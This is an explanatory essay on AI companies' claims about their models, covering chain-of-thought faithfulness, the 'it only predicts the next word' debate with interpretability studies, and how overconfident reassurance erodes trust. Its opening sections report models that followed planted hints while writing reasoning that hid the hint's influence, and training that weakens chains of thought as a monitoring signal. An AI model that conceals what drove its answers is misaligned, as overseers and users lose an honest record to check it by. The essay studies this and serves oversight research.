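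Models also wrote out many calculations that they could have done silently. That is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that further training could remove this habit. They saw a related habit change when they tested an open model, OLMo 3, after successive stages of its training. After an early stage, its reasoning often stated the conflict openly, as in "Given that the answer is B according to the metadata, I'll go with B". After the next stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to construct an argument for the planted answer and present it as its own. Among cases where it followed a hint, the share in which it concealed the hint's influence rose from 43% to 57%.

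Companies therefore have a reason not to reward a model for how its reasoning looks. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies if it wanted to use the text for monitoring. Such training can also happen by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward signal. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. This doesn't show that the models' displayed reasoning became less faithful, but it does make that reasoning less dependable as evidence of how they reach their answers.

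A different experiment tests whether the written steps influence the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in correct solutions written by a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. On grade-school word problems, the model then gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, so the altered step hardly mattered. The rate was 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 64.5% when they altered numbers in multistep arithmetic problems from that set.

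The written steps therefore mattered more on harder tasks, at least in this small model. A second small model showed the same pattern, and a third, trained specifically for reasoning, showed it more weakly because it tended to resist the errors. Jia and Mu claim only that the text influences the answer. They did not test whether it describes the computation inside the model.

A chain of thought can be necessary for a model's answer and still omit information from the prompt that also affected it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore treats necessity and completeness as separate properties. A loan assessment might depend on every line of a written calculation and also on the applicant's name, which the calculation never mentions. Conversely, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model continues to write out its working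 long after it has settled on an answer.

### Summaries of the reasoning

Many users don't see the chain of thought. OpenAI showed users of o1 a summary written by a model, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, wrote in 2025 that showing everything leads to "competitive distillation", in which rivals train their own models on the text. For o3-mini, the company told TechRadar that the model reviews the raw text, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas. Google also gives developers summaries. Anthropic switched to summaries with its Claude 4 models to prevent misuse, though it said at the time that most chains of thought were short enough to show in full.

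Companies have good reasons to keep a model's raw reasoning from users. It can be long and confusing, and it may contain dangerous information. Hiding it also lets a company leave it unpolished, which makes it more useful for monitoring.

But a summary adds another step at which information can disappear. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a hint in 70% of the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and the summary keeps half of those mentions. A user would then learn of the hint's influence in 35% of cases:

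0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The figure of one half is invented, but Young's results show how much of a model's reasoning can be missing from the text that users read. He searched the chains of thought and the final answers for words connected with the hint. On average, he found such words in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A keyword search is crude, and an answer need not repeat all the reasoning, but someone who read only that model's answers would never have learned about the hints.

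Summaries also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. Dhoot and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 from outside OpenAI, so they may have seen only summaries of its reasoning. If so, some of the hints that seemed to be missing may have appeared in the full reasoning. In the same test, the excess was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but 3 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose full reasoning anyone can read. The two models differ in many other ways, so summarizing may explain little of the gap. OpenAI could check by running the test on GPT-5.5's full reasoning.

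### What a company can truthfully say

A company that displays a raw chain of thought can say that the model wrote this text before its answer, and that writing it tends to improve answers to difficult questions. It can also say that the text often contains real steps towards the answer, especially when the model could not have got there without them. It has to add that the text may omit things that influenced the answer. If the product shows a summary instead, the company should label it as a summary and say what has been left out.

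A developer that wants to make a stronger claim about a model's displayed reasoning needs to test that model on the kind of task the claim covers. A company that sells a model for medical advice could plant irrelevant hints in patient records, count how often they change the diagnosis, and report how often the reasoning mentions them when they do. Doctors would then have an estimate of how often the displayed reasoning leaves out something that changed the diagnosis, which a general statement about transparency doesn't give them.

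The kind of failure also affects how useful the text is. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. A reader can spot that inconsistency and still use the rest of the working. If the text omits a shortcut the model used, it is incomplete but may still be informative. The most harmful case is a fluent argument for an answer that the model took from a hint, because careful reading may only make it more convincing.

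Users can still benefit from displayed reasoning without knowing whether it is faithful. If a model writes out a proof or a calculation, they can check each line, and a valid proof remains valid however the model found it. But users who want to know why a model rejected a job applicant can't check the text this way, and have to rely on it as a report of what happened. Google's promise that users could "see why it responded in a certain way" was about using the text as a report. Google could accurately have promised that users would see what the model wrote before it responded.

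## "It only predicts the next word": claims about understanding

People who want to play down chatbots often say that a language model only predicts the next word. This is true as a description of how developers train models. But it also implies that models only match word patterns, which researchers can test, and that models don't understand what they write, which depends partly on what "understand" means. People on both sides often mistakenly treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

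### What the experts have said

Even experts who believe models understand language accept that they are trained to predict the next word. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, agreed on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that models are just trying to predict the next word, but added that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". Although models still write one token at a time, next-word prediction is now an incomplete description of their training, because developers also reward them for whole answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

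*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, contains the best-known denial that language models understand. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". The first phrase is about mechanism and the second is about understanding, so someone could accept either without the other. The linguist Emily Bender was just as definite in slides for a medical audience, writing that it is "easy to imagine they have understood … but they haven't".

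Her argument rests on a thought experiment she published with Alexander Koller in 2020, which Weil recounts in a magazine profile of her. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

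The story includes a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when it faces something new. It also includes a claim about definitions, that even a helpful reply would mean nothing to the octopus. Today's models are in a better position than the octopus because their training text includes a lot about bears and sticks, and many also process images.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took the opposite view in March 2023, telling the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. "It's not statistics," he said, though he then added that in a sense it is. Later that year, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that a model's weights reflect statistical relationships among tokens. The two descriptions are compatible, but each suited its audience, since claims of deep understanding make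 a product sound impressive and the statistical description makes it look less like a copy of anyone's book.

Yann LeCun's objection is about what language models will be able to do. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying in May 2025 that reaching human-level AI by scaling up language models alone is "just not going to happen". *60 Minutes* viewers and LeCun's audiences could reasonably have reached opposite conclusions, each thinking that science had settled the matter.

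### A board game inside a network

The simplest way to test the claim about mechanism is to train a model on sequences from a world small enough to describe completely. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore needs to know the current colours of discs across the board to tell whether a move is legal.

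The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "D3" or "C5". The model received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about colours, and its only task was to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Memorization could not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy of the model without any games that begin with one of them. Its error rate on games that did begin with that move was only 0.02%.

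To test whether the model kept track of the board, researchers trained a probe, a small second network that predicts each square's state from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% on an untrained model, so the information came from what the model had learned and not just from the probe.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but the model might not use it. To test whether it did, the researchers changed the model's activity partway through its computation until the probe read, for example, a black disc on a square that held a white one. They left the list of moves unchanged. If the model worked only from patterns in that list, its predictions should have stayed much the same. Instead, they changed to fit the altered board.

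The researchers scored this by comparing the model's top predictions with the moves legal on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The table also includes a later study, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

| Change to the encoded board | Study | Average errors without the change | Average errors with it |
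|---|---|---|---|
| Disc flipped, ordinary position | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Disc flipped, position impossible in legal play | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc flipped by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc removed by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The most persuasive evidence comes from the impossible positions, which no sequence of legal moves can reach. The model could not have learned which moves to predict there from any game in its training data, so it must have computed those moves from the encoded board.

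Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, so the probe itself might have been doing some of the computation. A simple probe that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations could identify black and white discs only about 75% of the time. Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the model encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which no single weighted sum can do. When the researchers used the simple probe to identify "mine" and "yours" instead, it was right more than 99% of the time.

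They could then edit the model's representation of the board by adding a direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to its activations at each layer, much as Anthropic subtracted a direction in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method.

The encoded board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about halfway through a game, the model often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where researchers could first read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model uses a simpler mechanism late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the encoded board still changed predictions at that stage, so the model seems to use several mechanisms together.

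These experiments refute the general claim that a next-token predictor can contain only patterns of surface text. They don't show that a chatbot has a comparable picture of the real world, which is far larger and less orderly than an Othello board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it treats such results as support for the idea that language models can represent complex environments through "abstract, systematic reasoning". Training a model only on Othello strongly favors learning the game, whereas a chatbot's weights have to serve thousands of subjects. The experiments don't measure how well those weights represent each subject.

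### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues provided evidence from a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing parts of its computation. Their method showed how the model adds 36 and 59, and how it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could reach the answer, Austin, by combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also answer correctly in one step if its training text had often mentioned Dallas and Austin together.

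To tell these apart, the researchers built a replacement model, in which about 30 million features stand in for the original's neurons. They then traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour the word "Austin". The model also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so it used the two-step method and the shortcut at the same time.

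Because the replacement model is only an approximation, the team checked the result in Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt was still about Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". Simple word association can't explain this, since nothing in the prompt referred to California. The intermediate step affected the answer, much as the encoded board had in Othello.

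A second example concerned planning. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had started the second line. They also affected words before the rhyme. For instance, the "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with an animal. A model that considered only one word at a time would write most of the second line and then look for a rhyme.

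Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The same kind of edit had no effect at other positions in the couplet they studied most closely, so the plan was specific to the line break.

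Training on the next token can produce planning. After a line of verse ending in "had to grab it", the best prediction for the next few words depends on how the new line will end. Training adjusts the weights to improve those predictions, so it favors weights that make the model select a rhyme early over weights that make it wait until the last word. "It predicts the next word" describes the task without specifying what a model must compute to do it well.

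These examples are selected successes. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the other half, or the features may not have captured its planning. The examples show that a commercial model sometimes works through intermediate facts and sometimes plans ahead, but how often it does so is unknown.

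### Good predictions without the underlying law

Sutskever made the stronger claim that predicting well means understanding what produced the data. If so, a model that predicts the paths of planets almost perfectly should have learned something like the law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. It explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets in systems it had never seen. They then fine-tuned it on a related task, predicting the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives that force as

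F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law, or something equivalent, should have needed only a few examples.

Its predictions of the force were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the model's predictions for five different samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time. One of them was

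F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't even include the distance. When they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law for all five samples. The task was therefore possible, and the search program was not at fault.

One objection is that the test required information the training data didn't contain. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier sun, so no model could work out the mass from the path. To address this, Vafa and colleagues included two correct force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

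A more serious objection is that the model could predict the orbits without the law of gravity. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained why they have that shape. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so similar geometry was enough. This explains the result, but if a model can predict well without the underlying law whenever a shortcut is available, good prediction still doesn't guarantee understanding.

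Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The model had recovered little more of the board than its original task required. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which showed that a model uses an encoded board to choose moves, because Vafa and colleagues tested how well that encoding carries over to new tasks. It did carry over to some extent. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, a model that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

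Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's path and ten correct force values, and asked for the rest. The results were mostly poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and these models can state Newton's law when asked. The test shows that the models failed to recognize where the law applied, which is a weakness but different from not having learned it.

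### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

Inconsistency is another reason to doubt that models understand. Someone who understands how to count the mugs in a picture should be able to do it every time, even if the picture changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

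The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

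Much of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row is

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

The best models did considerably better than this because they got the same few questions wrong repeatedly. People would lose marks under the same rule. Individual human testers scored 90.8% on the original questions, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested the humans for consistency. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people had answered correctly, which raised the human score, and that at least one model had failed, which lowered the models' scores.

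A model that lacked a concept should fail all four questions in a family. But in 61% to 85% of the families where the 12 best models made any error, they missed only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. Most failures therefore look like slips on particular questions rather than missing concepts. Slips are better than ignorance, but they still make a model hard to rely on, since success on one question doesn't guarantee success on a near-copy.

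The term "stochastic parrot" describes an occasional failure of these models well, but it is a poor description of how they usually answer. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model either solved the familiar version of a riddle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. These failures made up less than 1% of all 58,752 answers, even though researchers had selected the questions because models got them wrong.

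About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found a similar weakness. Before its latest update, all eight models tested failed 461 of its 2,876 items on all three attempts. They all failed 61.8% of the counting items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, human testers did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did the reverse. Neither pattern fits a single scale of understanding that places models below people.

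### LeCun's exponential

LeCun has also made a prediction that anyone can check with numbers. In March 2024, as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records, he argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is then

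(1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 0.005% chance. LeCun acknowledged that he was making a strong assumption by treating the errors as independent, but he had used the same formula in slides for a 2023 debate to argue that models of this kind were "doomed".

LeCun's formula implies that a model should do worse the more it writes. Reasoning models, which began to appear later in 2024, do better when they write more. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash without written reasoning, it scored 8.0% on their strict measure. When they let it reason at length, it wrote an average of 3,473 tokens before answering and scored 44.7%. A larger model, Gemini 4 Neon, wrote an average of 9,852 tokens and answered correctly on 96.8% of single tries. For the formula to fit that result, the chance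 of a fatal error would have to be about one in 300,000 per token.

The mathematics is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover from an error is wrong. A model can read back a mistake it has written and correct it, so most errors don't ruin the answer. LeCun had good reason to raise the problem in 2023, when chatbots often went astray in long answers, but he overclaimed by presenting it as a permanent limit.

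Other parts of his case have held up better. In 2024 he observed that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours but AI systems can't, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. Sutskever has come to a similar view about how much experience AI systems need. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that this might help explain why they do so much better on tests than in practical use.

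Nobody can check LeCun's claim about human-level AI in the same way. He said "just" scaling up language models would not achieve it, and developers have meanwhile added new kinds of training, written reasoning and tools. Whatever their systems achieve, he can say it took more than scaling, so his claim is harder to disprove and less informative than it sounds.

### What a proof settles

In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Kelly and colleagues mention related work on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which implies the original. That work is written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

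The result refutes the claim that models can only repeat or reshuffle what people have already written. No training text contained a proof, because nobody had found one. Even if the proof recombines known techniques, so do most proofs by people, and the difficulty lies in finding a combination that works. Luck can't explain the result either. Suppose a proof has 500 steps, and at each step someone who knows only the style of mathematical writing would find ten continuations equally plausible. If one of the ten is right, the chance of writing the whole proof by style alone is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. Using a program to reject failed attempts wouldn't help, because at those odds the model would never produce a correct one.

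It also counts against the prediction that long chains of reasoning must fail. AI systems that work on such problems may make many attempts and use programs to check their work along the way, so it is reasonable to credit the whole system rather than a single pass through a language model.

The proof doesn't settle whether the system understands mathematics. A proof checker confirms that each line follows from earlier lines according to fixed rules. It would accept the same text from a professor, a language model or a random generator, so its acceptance isn't evidence that the author understood the proof. Bender also holds that meaning comes from the connection between words and something outside language, such as a speaker's intentions or a physical object. Mathematics is an unusually poor subject for testing that claim because a formal proof is valid whatever its symbols refer to.

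Suppose two people agree on everything the system did and on every computation inside it. One defines understanding as the ability to use ideas correctly in new situations, and concludes that the system understood a good deal. The other thinks understanding requires experience of the world or an intention to communicate, and concludes that the system understood nothing. More experiments won't resolve their disagreement, because it is about what "understanding" means. The audience therefore learns very little from a public statement that models do or don't understand unless the speaker says which definition applies.

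### The versions that hold up

"It only predicts the next word" accurately describes how a model produces text, but it is false as a description of what happens inside the Othello model or in the examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bender and her co-authors were writing about weaker models in 2021, before either experiment. But nobody had shown that models worked by haphazard stitching, so their description went beyond the evidence even then. Anyone who repeats it today as a general account of how models work is overclaiming. The view that models lack understanding because they lack experience or intentions remains defensible, as long as the speaker presents it as a philosophical position and not as a finding about the technology.

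Hinton and Sutskever were right that predicting text can force a model to represent some of what lies behind the text. The Othello experiments had already shown this in a simple case when they spoke. But Hinton said that a model *has to* understand sentences to predict the next word, and Sutskever said that predicting well *means* understanding reality. No experiment had shown either, and the orbit model is a counterexample to Sutskever's claim. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that prediction can often lead to understanding.

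Both slogans are poor guides for people who use the technology. A doctor who hears that a chatbot only predicts words may dismiss a correct diagnosis. If the doctor hears instead that it understands medicine, they may trust it on a case that differs from the textbook in one detail. A developer could more usefully explain that the model writes one token at a time, that it sometimes works out intermediate facts and plans ahead to do so, and that researchers can trace this only in some cases. The developer could also report how often the model's answer changes when someone rewords the question.

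## What inaccurate reassurance does to later trust

Many more people have a stake in a developer's safety claims, such as an assurance that a model won't help anyone build a weapon, than in whether a model contains a particular copyrighted novel. Outsiders can rarely check safety claims, so they judge them partly by the developer's record. If a developer's confident account of how a model works proves wrong, researchers can use probability theory to calculate how much less people should believe its next safety claim, given certain assumptions. They need experiments and surveys to measure how much less people actually believe it.

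### How far belief should fall

Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a speaker is careful. Careful speakers' confident claims are true 95% of the time and careless speakers' 60%. The listener should then believe a confident claim with a probability of

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88%

Now one claim turns out to be false. Careful speakers make false claims 5% of the time and careless ones 40%, so the chance that this speaker is careful falls to

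(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.04 ÷ 0.12 = 1/3

and belief in the next claim falls to

1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.60 ≈ 72%

A speaker loses a reputation for being careful faster than they can regain it. If 5% of a careful speaker's claims are false, compared with 40% of a careless speaker's, one false claim divides the odds that the speaker is careful by eight (40% ÷ 5%), while a true one multiplies them by only about 1.6 (95% ÷ 60%). The listener would need to confirm five true claims to return to their original opinion.

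The calculation treats a company as a single speaker, but lawyers write its court filings and researchers write its safety reports. Suppose there is an even chance that the two teams have the same standards, and that if they don't, a filing is no evidence about the researchers. A false claim by the lawyers then lowers belief in the researchers' next claim only to 80%.

Readers also expect a legal filing to be one-sided. If careful speakers' claims in filings are true 75% of the time and careless speakers' 50%, a false claim is weaker evidence of carelessness, and belief in a later safety claim falls to 83%. With both adjustments, it falls only to about 86%, so a listener could reasonably disregard one bad filing.

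Failing to correct an error can damage trust as much as making it. Suppose careful speakers correct a disproved claim 70% of the time and careless speakers 20%. If the false filing isn't corrected, belief falls further, from 83% to 75%. The 2023 filings apparently have not been corrected.

| What the listener learns | Chance that the later speaker is careful | Belief in the later safety claim |
|---|---|---|
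| Nothing yet | 80% | 88% |
| One similar claim was false | 33% | 72% |
| Two similar claims were false | 6% | 62% |
| Another team's claim was false | 57% | 80% |
| A claim in a legal filing was false | 67% | 83% |
| The same, and nobody corrected it | 43% | 75% |

All the inputs are invented, and a listener who thinks the disputed claim was true on a fair reading should adjust by less.

It is reasonable to extend some of this doubt to safety claims, because the incentives are similar. A company that denied storing copies had a lot of money at stake, and so does a company that declares a new model safe to release. By the same logic, people should give more credit to statements that hurt the speaker, such as Anthropic's report that its model's written reasoning usually left out the hints that had changed its answers.

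A wrong explanation may also show how little anyone knows about these systems. "The model contains no copies" and "the model has no dangerous tendencies" are both claims that something is absent, and a test can miss what it is meant to detect, as Anthropic's usual tests did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a reason to doubt such claims from any developer, even one that has never made a false statement.

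### Confident announcements that turn out wrong

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested how people react when new evidence contradicts a confident official. In November 2020, the researchers asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. A random half read a confident version, which began "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective" and promised that the vaccine would significantly reduce infections. The others read that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

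At first, readers of the confident and cautious versions trusted the official equally. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among readers of the confident version, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.55). If trust scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the cautious version would trust the official more than a randomly chosen reader of the confident one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the version made no difference.

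The cautious announcement was also wrong, because 40% lies outside its range, but its readers were right to hold the error against the official less. Suppose hedged claims are true 70% of the time when they come from careful speakers and 60% of the time when they come from careless ones. A false hedged claim then lowers the chance that the speaker is careful only from 80% to 75%, whereas a false confident claim lowered it to 33%.

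The experiment has clear limits as evidence about AI companies. The announcement was hypothetical and came from a government, and the two versions differed in several ways at once, so the result doesn't show whether the range, the explanation or the softer wording protected trust. Participants started with little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, averaging 2.1 on a five-point scale, which makes the result more relevant to AI companies because they also start with little trust. The ratings show that trust fell, but a five-point scale can't show whether it fell by the right amount.

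Batteux and colleagues review earlier research with mixed results. People who learned that a terrorist attack had occurred thought better of forecasters who had admitted uncertainty, but a study of geological forecasts found no such difference. In a study of financial forecasts, investors lost trust in forecasters who had been confident and wrong, but kept their money in the investment.

### What admitting uncertainty costs

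A company might avoid qualifications for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, four online with 4,249 participants and one with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Participants read short news-style texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a range, and some read that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

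| Way of stating uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Explicit statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The changes are in standard deviations, pooled over the four online experiments. A numerical range hardly reduced trust in the source, while a vague verbal warning reduced it somewhat. In the BBC experiment, some readers of a real article saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw only 3.9%. Adding just the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but mostly because readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty.

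*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes less reassuring results from older studies, in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

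These results suggest that a developer would do better to give a measured rate with a range than a flat denial or a vague admission. "Our tests extracted long passages from 1% to 3% of the books we tried" would probably reduce trust less than "our models may sometimes memorize text". The evidence is indirect, because the BBC's readers already thought well of the statisticians, and a company that many people distrust may benefit less from being precise.

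Judged only by its effect on trust, overconfidence seems unwise, since the vaccine official gained no trust from it and lost more later. But that loss happens only if someone discovers the error, and a company may accept that risk for the sake of a legal defence.

### Incompetence, dishonesty and repair

Psychologists distinguish failures of competence, in which someone gets something wrong, from failures of integrity, in which someone is dishonest or breaks a rule. *Denial and Empathy*, a study of trust between employees, summarizes research finding that trust tends to fall further after a failure of integrity. In experiments that measured outcomes such as whether participants would hire the person, an apology worked better after a failure of competence, and a denial worked better after an alleged failure of integrity. Apologizing for dishonesty worked poorly, perhaps because it confirms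 the charge. Refusing to comment also worked poorly.

*Is Trust for Sale?*, which studies financial compensation as a remedy, reports the same pattern but warns that a denial is very risky if proof of guilt emerges later. The form of an apology may matter too. *Verbal or Written?* (Gao and Yan, 2022) reports three experiments in which written apologies restored more trust than spoken ones after failures of integrity, while spoken apologies restored more after failures of competence.

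Most of this research concerns individuals, not companies with millions of customers. If the findings also apply to companies, one that has misled people does best to deny it, as long as nobody can prove otherwise. Developers of open-weight models can't safely assume that nobody will, because people who have downloaded a model can test it years later with methods that didn't exist when the company described it. For commercial models, lawsuits can expose internal records, as the *New York Times* case has begun to do.

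The same overclaim can look like a mistake or a lie. OpenAI could not easily claim ignorance of memorization, because it had acknowledged it in a footnote. John Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter declaring the black-box problem solved. Admitting carelessness in this way should be less damaging than being accused of lying.

### British beef before 1996

The British government's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is an example of sincere reassurance failing on a national scale. From the first years of the epidemic, officials knew that BSE was a danger to cattle but not whether it was a danger to people. They took precautions against both risks while repeatedly telling the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. By the time an official inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in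 2000, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying of the human form of the disease.

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Officials believed the risk to people was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist reaction. The inquiry nevertheless called the "campaign of reassurance" a mistake. It concluded that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and that confidence in government statements about risk was "a further casualty".

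Some of the reassurances were true on a narrow reading. Officials meant that beef was safe as long as farmers and slaughterhouses followed the precautions, but some statements left out that condition. The BSE Inquiry found that these statements gave the impression that BSE couldn't infect people at all, and that this impression contributed significantly to the later sense of betrayal. A developer that says its chatbot doesn't reproduce books, without mentioning that this depends on a filter, leaves out a similar condition.

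Researchers first expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a disease of sheep. The growing evidence against that theory was never secret, but nobody told the public that it changed how likely human infection looked. Stephen Dorrell, a former health secretary, said after the report appeared that he regretted having claimed there was "no conceivable risk from beef", according to the BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000). His claim overstated a judgment that the risk was small by ruling out any imaginable risk.

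The reassurance may also have made beef less safe. According to the BSE Inquiry, the people carrying out and enforcing the precautions didn't know that human lives might depend on them, and the belief that BSE posed no threat to people affected how rigorously they worked. Wrong explanations of AI models could do similar harm. For example, a business that believes a model holds no personal data has little reason to protect the model's weights.

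The case is weaker evidence about trust itself. The inquiry judged why people felt betrayed but didn't run an experiment, and the deaths would have damaged confidence in the government even if ministers had chosen every word carefully. The inquiry's findings can support the claim that reassurance made the reaction worse. The Independent reported that one of its lessons was that expert advisers should not water down their risk assessments for fear of alarming the public.

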